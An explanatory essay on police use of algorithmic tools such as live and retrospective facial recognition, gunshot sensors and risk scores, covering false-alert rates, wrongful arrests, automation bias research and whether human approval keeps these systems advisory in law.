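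| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 19 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 53% |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

The railway system made the fewest errors per face scanned of the three systems, but its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate how often its alerts are wrong. None of these counts includes people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert, because the police have no way of knowing who they were.

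A correct alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. Western Australia's police made 122 arrests but also approached 146 registered sex offenders, presumably in most cases to check on people who had committed no new offence.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition in London between September 2024 and September 2025. Ten alerts in that period were false. Officers arrested none of the ten people and did not stop four of them, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. If every arrest began with an alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were false.

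Eight of those ten people were black. Chance is a poor explanation, even with so few cases. If 40% of the passers-by had been black, a higher share than in any London borough, eight or more of the ten would be black only about 1% of the time. The algorithm may make more errors with black faces. The makeup of the watchlist may also matter, because strangers who look alike tend to be of the same ethnic group. If black people are over-represented on the list, black passers-by have more chances of a false match, even if the algorithm compares every pair of faces equally well.

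The Metropolitan Police's later figures are less complete. In 2026 the force reported, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, more than 2,100 arrests in total, and 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the previous year. Biometric Update puts the number of faces for the previous year at 4.2 million, so the two counts probably cover different periods. The force had not published a new annual report by early November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

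At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, facial recognition cameras produced 214 alerts and contributed to 121 arrests, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026), an Arabic news report. Officers also identified 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them over breaches of their registration conditions or other restrictions. Arab48 does not report how many alerts were false.

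### A search through 19 million photographs

A retrospective search starts with a picture from a closed-circuit camera, phone, dashcam or social media. An investigator sends it to a trained operator, who compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database, as the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains. The system returns a list of similar faces. If the operator thinks one is a match, an investigating officer is supposed to review it along with all the other evidence, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

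The culprit may not be in the database, but the software still looks for the closest faces, and in a large collection some innocent person will often resemble the culprit. In the earlier example, a live system with 5,000 people on its watchlist wrongly flags 0.01% of passers-by, which means it wrongly matches two people's faces about once in 50 million comparisons. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million photographs. At the same threshold, a search for someone who isn't in it would return 0.38 false matches on average, and about one search in three would return at least one innocent person.

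This result shows that a false-alert rate measured on a short watchlist is a poor guide to a search through millions of pictures. Crime footage is also often dark, blurred or filmed from above, whereas police position live cameras so that people walk towards them. The result is not an estimate of how often British searches go wrong, because real searches use other algorithms and thresholds.

In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups than for others at the threshold police were using. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. Chief constables heard of the change in November 2024, and later that month the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered the threshold again after forces complained, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective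 facial recognition helps*.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, revealed that the forces had objected to the fairer setting because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Their objection had some merit, because a stricter threshold does miss real culprits. But a looser one harms people who have no part in the investigation, and it harms women, young people and ethnic minorities more than others.

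### Why a line-up is not a second opinion

Police often test a facial recognition match by putting the suspect's photograph in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. This is a weak check, because the software selected the suspect for looking like the man in the footage. A witness who remembers the culprit is likely to choose the suspect for the same reason, whether or not he was there. A line-up would be a sound check if investigators had found the suspect in some other way, such as through a fingerprint.

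Suppose the police think there is a one-in-three chance that a matched man is guilty. A witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the witness picks the matched man, the odds of guilt rise sixfold, from 1:2 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.2, and the chance of guilt is still below 40%. An investigator who treats the matched man as an ordinary suspect will take the witness's choice as strong evidence of guilt, although it adds very little.

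In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The Jacksonville sheriff's software returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a "93% match", and two witnesses then picked his photograph. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The 93% was a similarity score, and the witnesses had confirmed only that Dillon looked like the suspect.

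A face match can worsen other weaknesses in line-ups. Police in St Louis, Missouri, used a match to build a case against Christopher Gatlin over an assault on a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack, and officers prompted him during the line-up before he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

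### Two arrests far from the crime

In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the web, and it returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a match. After the result reached the Fargo police, a detective there compared her pictures with footage of the suspect and wrote that she appeared to be the same woman, based on her facial features, build and hair.

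On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint at her home, where she was looking after young children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail because she was held as a fugitive from North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Officers then took her to Fargo. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was using her account in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, but by then she had lost her home, car and dog.

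Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, acknowledged errors in March 2026 but did not apologise to her. He said his detectives had relied on another department's system without understanding how it worked, and would no longer do so. He also said they had taken investigative steps beyond the software's result. The main step, however, was a second look at the same resemblance. Any investigator could have asked for the bank records before the arrest.

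In early 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a retrospective facial recognition search linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He offered the officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they held him in custody for about nine hours. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that neighbours saw him leave in handcuffs. Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger.

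The force apologised for his distress. It said the officers arrested him because they judged by eye that he matched the footage, and that racial profiling had played no part. On this account the officers made the decision, but the software had first picked out a face that would look to them like a match.

The search found Choudhury only because the police had his photograph from a wrongful arrest in 2021, when he had been the victim of an attack. His second wrongful arrest produced another photograph, which he fears will lead to a third arrest.

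### How often officers skip the check

The Federation of American Scientists reports that mistaken face matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is unknown because suspects may never learn that police used facial recognition to identify them. British records have similar gaps. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026 and could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

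HMICFRS visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency and found that experienced investigators generally knew they had to corroborate a facial recognition match, but some junior ones did not. Less experienced investigators, who were more likely to misunderstand a match, also asked for searches more often. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the finding that, in a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

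At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and they may not be typical. Detectives who receive the results but have no access to the database may well know less.

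Supervisors would struggle to spot the mistakes. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to LBC, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. Inspectors also found custody photographs still in use that forces should have deleted.

Police chiefs agree with the inspectors on the principle. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database nationally, replied that a match gives investigators leads rather than evidence, and that forces were already strengthening training and oversight. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS considers the technology valuable and proportionate when officers use it properly. It made 16 recommendations, and the government plans a new law.

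The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, audited five police forces and found that they complied with the law more fully in live facial recognition deployments than in retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. One reason may be that a live deployment has a commander, a fixed place and a count of alerts, while a retrospective search is one of more than 300,000 requests a year.

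### Guns, bangs and number plates

Other alerts leave officers less time. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had put an empty crisp packet in his pocket. An Omnilert program that searches the school's camera footage for guns sent an alert. Police officers arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They found no weapon.

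Before police handcuffed anyone, school security staff had reviewed the image, seen no gun and correctly cancelled the alert. But the principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said its system had functioned as intended, because it flags possible weapons for people to verify. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Both statements may be true. The patrols received the warning as a report from a school of a person with a gun, and were not told that its only source was an image that reviewers had already rejected.

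Gunshot sensors raise the same problem. ShotSpotter, a product of SoundThinking, uses microphones to locate bangs that may be gunfire. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a stop in Peoria, Illinois. Early one morning, an officer drove towards the source of a ShotSpotter alert and stopped the only car he saw coming away from it. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had a gunshot wound, and police found a handgun under his seat.

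Two of the three judges upheld the stop, relying on other evidence as well as the sensor alert. Residents had phoned the emergency number, the officer arrived within minutes, the street was almost empty, and he had dealt with gunfire there before. The court compared the sensor to an anonymous informant and doubted that a single alert would give reasonable suspicion, the standard US police must meet to stop someone briefly. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because the officer had no description of a car and would have stopped whichever one came along.

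In 2021 Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9% of them. The other 91% were not necessarily false, because a shooting can leave no evidence behind, but an officer who answers an alert will usually meet people with no visible link to a shooting. Some officers also cited the number of past alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone, so the sensors could increase suspicion of a neighbourhood, much as a crime forecast can.

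A number-plate hit is the easiest alert to check, because anyone can read a plate. In San Francisco in 2009, a camera misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen grey truck. Officers stopped Green, pointed guns at her and made her kneel in handcuffs before anyone compared the plates. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

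A correct plate reading can still lead police to stop the wrong car. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police ordered Brittney Gilliam and four children out of their car, made them lie on the ground and handcuffed some of them. Their plate number matched a stolen vehicle's, but nobody had checked the rest of the record, which was for a motorcycle registered in Montana.

### Evidence that does not depend on the machine

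The strictest widely known rule on face matches comes from Detroit. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. A search had matched poor shop footage with his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor had then picked him from a photo line-up. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the same footage. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

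In a June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and changed its rules. Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review its cases since 2017 in which police had used a match to obtain an arrest warrant.

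"Independent" evidence is hard to define, but a useful test is whether the evidence would look the same if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. A detective's comparison of two photographs would look the same, as would a witness's choice from a line-up. Bank records, phone locations, fingerprints and stolen goods would probably differ. By this test, the Fargo detective's comparison in the Lipps case and the visual assessment that Thames Valley Police relied on both added almost nothing. Evidence that only fails to rule someone out, such as living in the right city, also adds little.

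Under this rule, some culprits may go free because investigators find nothing to support a correct match. Nobody can say how many, because HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show how retrospective searches had improved their performance. But when the crime is already over and the suspect has a settled address, taking a few days to check bank records or an alibi does very little harm to an investigation, and it would have spared Lipps more than five months in jail.

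Urgent alerts need a looser standard, since an officer can't ask for phone records while someone may be holding a gun. The officer can still fit the response to the evidence. A second look at the image would have been enough at Kenwood, as would a glance at the car in San Francisco. Dispatchers can also tell patrols that a report comes from a machine and whether a person has confirmed it. If none of this is possible, police may still have to approach, but an unconfirmed alert is weak grounds for pointing guns at a teenager.

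Live facial recognition falls between these cases. Officers rarely have independent evidence that a passer-by is the person on the list before they speak to him, so a strict rule requiring it would end the technology's use. They can get that evidence in a short conversation, from a name, a document or a tattoo, and the warrant, rather than the match, is the reason for arrest. An alert from a system with a good record can therefore justify a polite approach and a question, but not holding someone like Thompson after his documents have indicated that he is someone else.

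US immigration officers appear to work by the opposite rule. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a name and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that officials had told his staff they regarded an apparent match as definitive. By that account, an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app contradicted it. The Department of Homeland Security calls the app a lawful tool for checking identity and status. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that he had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names.

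## Does human approval keep a system advisory?

Before the arrests of Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury, police officers compared the pictures themselves and agreed with the software. Both systems were officially advisory, but human approval keeps a system advisory only if the reviewer would refuse when the evidence contradicted the software. If the reviewer would approve almost anything, the software is in effect making the decision. Researchers have tested how people respond to recommendations from software, and several agencies have published how often their staff reject them.

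### Deferring to the machine, or to oneself

Much of the early evidence on automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite evidence against it, comes from simulated cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments, and some also had a computer that prompted them about problems. When the computer failed to give a prompt, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments. When the computer gave a wrong prompt, its users often followed it even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

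An officer who arrests an innocent man because of a face match makes what psychologists call an error of commission, or a wrong action. An officer who leaves a woman without protection because software rated her as safe makes an error of omission, or a missed problem. The second kind of error is harder to notice because nothing happens at the time.

Selective adherence is roughly the opposite of automation bias. A person follows the machine's advice when it confirms what they already believe and discounts it when it doesn't. This reviewer may catch a recommendation that looks odd, but will approve one that matches a prejudice. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the aim as for police to rely on AI without stubbornly rejecting its advice or complacently accepting it.

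### Experiments with officers and officials

In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested which of these tendencies police show. They sent a survey to about 400 Dutch street officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two places. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. Earlier interviews had established which place most officers would choose. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars. The researchers varied at random whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

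Officers trusted the system more when it recommended the expected place (about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when it recommended the other place (4.9). Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the recommendation by about 28%. The researchers conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than blind trust in AI.

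That conclusion is a little strong for a gap of 0.4 points. Officers still scored the unexpected recommendations above the midpoint of the scale, and neither place was objectively wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often officers follow a mistake. They were also using the system for the first time, and Selten and colleagues note that automation bias appears mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, which is also where an officer has most reason to stop checking.

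In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to make a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

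The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the families were from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, recent news about algorithms can change how people review a machine's advice.

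Explanations can make reviewers more comfortable approving a system's advice without making their decisions more accurate, although many designers hope they will help reviewers spot mistakes. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in text, pictures or both on retired police officers and lay people who used a crime forecasting system. The combined form increased the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, and none of the forms helped people trust the system only when trust was warranted.

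### Risk scores in the laboratory and the courtroom

Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 online participants in 2019 to predict whether arrested people would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released. Participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They also responded to the score differently by race, tending to raise their risk predictions for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

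In a second experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021, 2,140 participants estimated defendants' risk and decided whether to release them. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to differences in risk when deciding than those who did not. The score changed how people made the decision, although officials usually describe a score as information for a decision that remains the person's own.

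The best evidence on real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors to recommend conditions for pretrial release. Judges saw the recommendation in a random subset of 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it. Their error rates in judging who would reoffend did not differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendation.

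The 70% figure measures how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation, not how much the recommendation influenced them. Judges would have made many of the same decisions without seeing it. The trial could separate agreement from influence only because it had a control group, which almost no police force has.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. These findings may not apply to police, because an officer with a queue of reports may lack a judge's independence, the chance to hear lawyers argue and the authority to disagree.

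### How often people say no

Spain's VioGén is one of the most heavily used police risk tools in the world. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and a statistical formula rates the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating leads to a set of protective measures. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, published by AlgorithmWatch, explains that police occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores and give those with the highest an alarm button. Morondo Taramundi, a scholar at the University of Deusto, therefore calls the system semi-automated.

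The ratings can also contribute to coercion, because judges can use them when they consider restraining orders against the man. Police protection starts at medium risk, so a rating that is too low can leave a woman without it, although this does not coerce anyone.

Officers keep VioGén's rating in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure a decade later to *The New York Times*, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which was done without access to the system's code or data, infers that officers treat the rating as more than a recommendation and delegate their decisions to it. The auditors also cite research suggesting that officers question the rating less when they have more work.

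Delegation is a plausible explanation for the 95%, but there are at least two others. Officers complete the questionnaire, so their judgement may already have shaped the rating before they approve it. They may also be unable to correct a rating they think is too high. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, officers can raise a rating but not lower it, so these cases would count as agreement.

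Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. *The New York Times* examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. Even a useful formula could produce this result, because a large group of women at low risk can suffer more killings in total than a small group at high risk, but the deaths show why officers need to look beyond the rating. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. Spain's 2025 revision of the system removed the "negligible" level.

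In Catalonia, prison staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will commit another violent offence. The result feeds into decisions on temporary leave and parole, so it affects how long someone stays confined. Staff changed 3.2% of the results, according to figures from the Catalan authorities that journalists reported in 2021. A judge may later review the case, but the file already contains the score.

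An agency can also prevent disagreement by changing what a tool can recommend. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. The tool could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered it in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release.

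In *Velesaca v. Decker*, detainees in New York used ICE's own data to allege that the local ICE office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. In March 2020, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the policy.

The altered software was probably not the only cause of that fall, because the office's managers wanted more detention. But after the change, an officer who favoured release had to act against the system or persuade a supervisor, while one who favoured detention only had to agree. Officers still approved each case, so a chart of the process would have looked the same before and after.

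### A high override rate is no better as proof

London's early trials of live facial recognition show that reviewers can reject many alerts and still approve mostly wrong ones. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments and published their results in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, operators rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist. The researchers described a presumption in favour of intervening. The software has improved greatly since, so the count is useful mainly as evidence about human review.

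The operators overrode the system 38% of the time, several times the rate for Spanish police officers, but nearly two-thirds of the people who were then stopped were the wrong ones. Nobody knows how many of the operators' 16 rejections were correct, because those people were not stopped.

An override rate doesn't show whether human review reduces errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 20, of which 10 are wrong. She has agreed with the system 98% of the time, but 40 of the 50 errors have passed. If each case has only two possible outcomes, she has also turned 10 correct recommendations into mistakes, so the total is 50 wrong outcomes, the same as without review.

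Other reviewers could have the same agreement rate and very different results:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Agreement | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Rejects only errors, but misses most | 20 | 0 | 98% | 30 |
| The reviewer in the example | 10 | 10 | 98% | 50 |
| Picks 20 at random | 1 | 19 | 98% | 68 |
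| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Officers agree with VioGén's ratings 95% of the time. If 5% of the ratings were wrong, that agreement rate could come from officers who correct every error and change nothing else, or from officers who change 5% of ratings almost at random.

In general, the override rate is:

ec + (1 − e)w

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and w is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. In the example, e is 5%, c is 20% and w is about 1.05%, which gives an override rate of 2%. If an agency publishes only the override rate, readers can't work out e, c or w from it. Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

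Even this treats every mistake as equally bad. When a reviewer checks recommended arrests, preventing 10 wrongful ones may matter more than delaying 10 justified ones. For VioGén, an unnecessary patrol does far less harm than a missed threat, which is a reasonable argument for letting officers raise a rating but not lower it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

The most direct way to measure c is to insert errors that the tester knows about. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test.

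A police version would mix wrong recommendations into the ordinary workload without telling reviewers which ones. For a retrospective face search, a tester could submit a photograph of a volunteer who is not in the custody database. Any face the software returned would then belong to the wrong person, and the tester could see whether the operator passed it to an investigator. The tester must intercept every approved case before anyone acts on it, since a test that led to a real arrest would be indefensible.

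Suppose a tester plants 100 errors over several months and the reviewer rejects 20. Her catch rate is about 20%, with a plausible range of 13 to 29%. With only ten planted errors and two caught, the range would be about 6 to 51%, too wide to be much use. The tester also needs to include recommendations known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The result also helps estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches about one in five and rejected 10 real errors over the same period, there were probably around 50 in total, and the reviewer missed about 40. Software engineers have used this reasoning since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

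Planting errors to test reviewers may also make them more alert, because they see more errors than usual. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Any added alertness would help an agency that wants good review, but it would also make the measured catch rate higher than in an ordinary week.

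There is little sign that police forces routinely do this with their AI systems. The 2026 inspection of facial recognition in England and Wales found that many forces could not document even a simple audit of 1% of their searches.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who worked on the risk-score experiments, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such weaknesses undermine human oversight as an approach to regulation. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. When critics object that a tool is biased or unreliable, an agency can point to the official who has the last word, and then adopt a tool that it could not otherwise have defended.

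VioGén gives some support to this argument. A 2015 Spanish law requires audits and other governance measures for automated administrative acts, but Eticas reports that it covers only acts with no human involvement. An officer's approval therefore exempts VioGén from these requirements, even though officers change only about one rating in twenty.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the task and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review both. He doesn't want agencies to let the tool act alone. The testing need not take long. The Dutch experiment gathered its data in about three weeks, which weakens the possible objection that his requirements would delay useful tools for years.

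Approval also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her 2019 paper discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused largely on the operators and pilots.

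The handcuffing of Taki Allen at Kenwood High School has some of these features. Omnilert defended its gun detector, which left the principal as the most visible person at fault because she had missed the cancellation. She did make a mistake, but someone had also designed a process that could send armed officers to a teenager because one message went unread.

A *responsibility gap* arises when it seems unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines may be unable to predict or control what the machines do, so it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, one person receives more blame than their control over the system warrants.

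A more ordinary version of the gap appears in German police work. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024) draws on interviews with investigators, data analysts and other police staff. Investigators often did not understand how the systems worked, while analysts did not always know enough about a case to judge what a result meant. Individual and organisational responsibility often appeared unclear. A mistaken result could pass through several people who each assumed someone else could check it.

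One answer to Matthias is that the organisation that chose the system remains responsible even if no individual deserves blame. A police force that could not predict its software's behaviour still decided to rely on it. This fits the view that a fine issued by a program is the act of the authority that runs the program. This answer establishes who should pay compensation and change the procedure, but it is less help to someone who wants to know why a particular officer believed a particular match.

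### Would people do better alone?

Critics of automation can overstate how good unaided judgement is. A 2018 study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people facing minor charges. In the researchers' simulation, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime, though no court has achieved these gains.

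Overrides can also make results worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that when judges overrode a bail algorithm's recommendations, about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In Virginia, departures from a sentencing tool tended to bring longer sentences for black defendants.

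In Dane County, the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did and imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it, which is a reason not to give the algorithm the last word. Whether a person improves on a machine depends on the tool, the person and what information the person has that the tool lacks. A patrol officer who has just seen a suspect's passport has important information that the camera lacks, while an officer who looks again at the same two photographs has almost no extra information.

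*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue can remove that control. *Humans in the lead* (Shoosmiths, 2026) describes a case in which an Austrian court looked for related features, including routine scrutiny, records and training in independent assessment. UK law has its own test of meaningful human involvement.

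Two studies offer some evidence on how to meet these conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses from an automated aid later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about them. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Training should therefore expose people to real failures of the system as well as warn them that it can fail.

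It also matters when a reviewer sees the recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. An investigator could write down what the other evidence shows before opening a face search result.

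Checking an AI system's output takes time. Faas and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. Police could do the same with poor-quality images or incomplete records, if the vendor or the force has found out where the system is weak.

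A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations needs about four hours, while one who spends five minutes on each, opening the file and looking for evidence against the recommendation, needs about 83 hours. A force that budgets only four hours gives its reviewers no time to look for reasons to refuse.

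## When does the law treat a machine's output as the decision?

Suppose police have charged a man with assaulting his partner and must decide whether to release him on bail or hold him until his first court hearing. Software rates his risk of committing another offence as high, based on his age, address and past arrests. A custody officer reads the rating and holds him. Officers in this force follow the rating in 95% of cases, about as often as Spanish police keep the ratings VioGén produces.

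Locking the man up is coercive whether the officer or the software made the decision. But who made it affects whether the police force needed specific legal authority, what the police must tell him, and whether he can demand that a person reconsider his case. Legislators and courts have written several tests for deciding who made the decision, and the result in this man's case depends on which test applies.

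### The word "solely"

The best-known test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their behaviour. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

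Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated for the purposes of Article 22 even if someone clicks "approve". To take the decision outside that category, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and the review must be more than a token gesture. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a 2023 case against Uber, which had shut drivers out of their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge.

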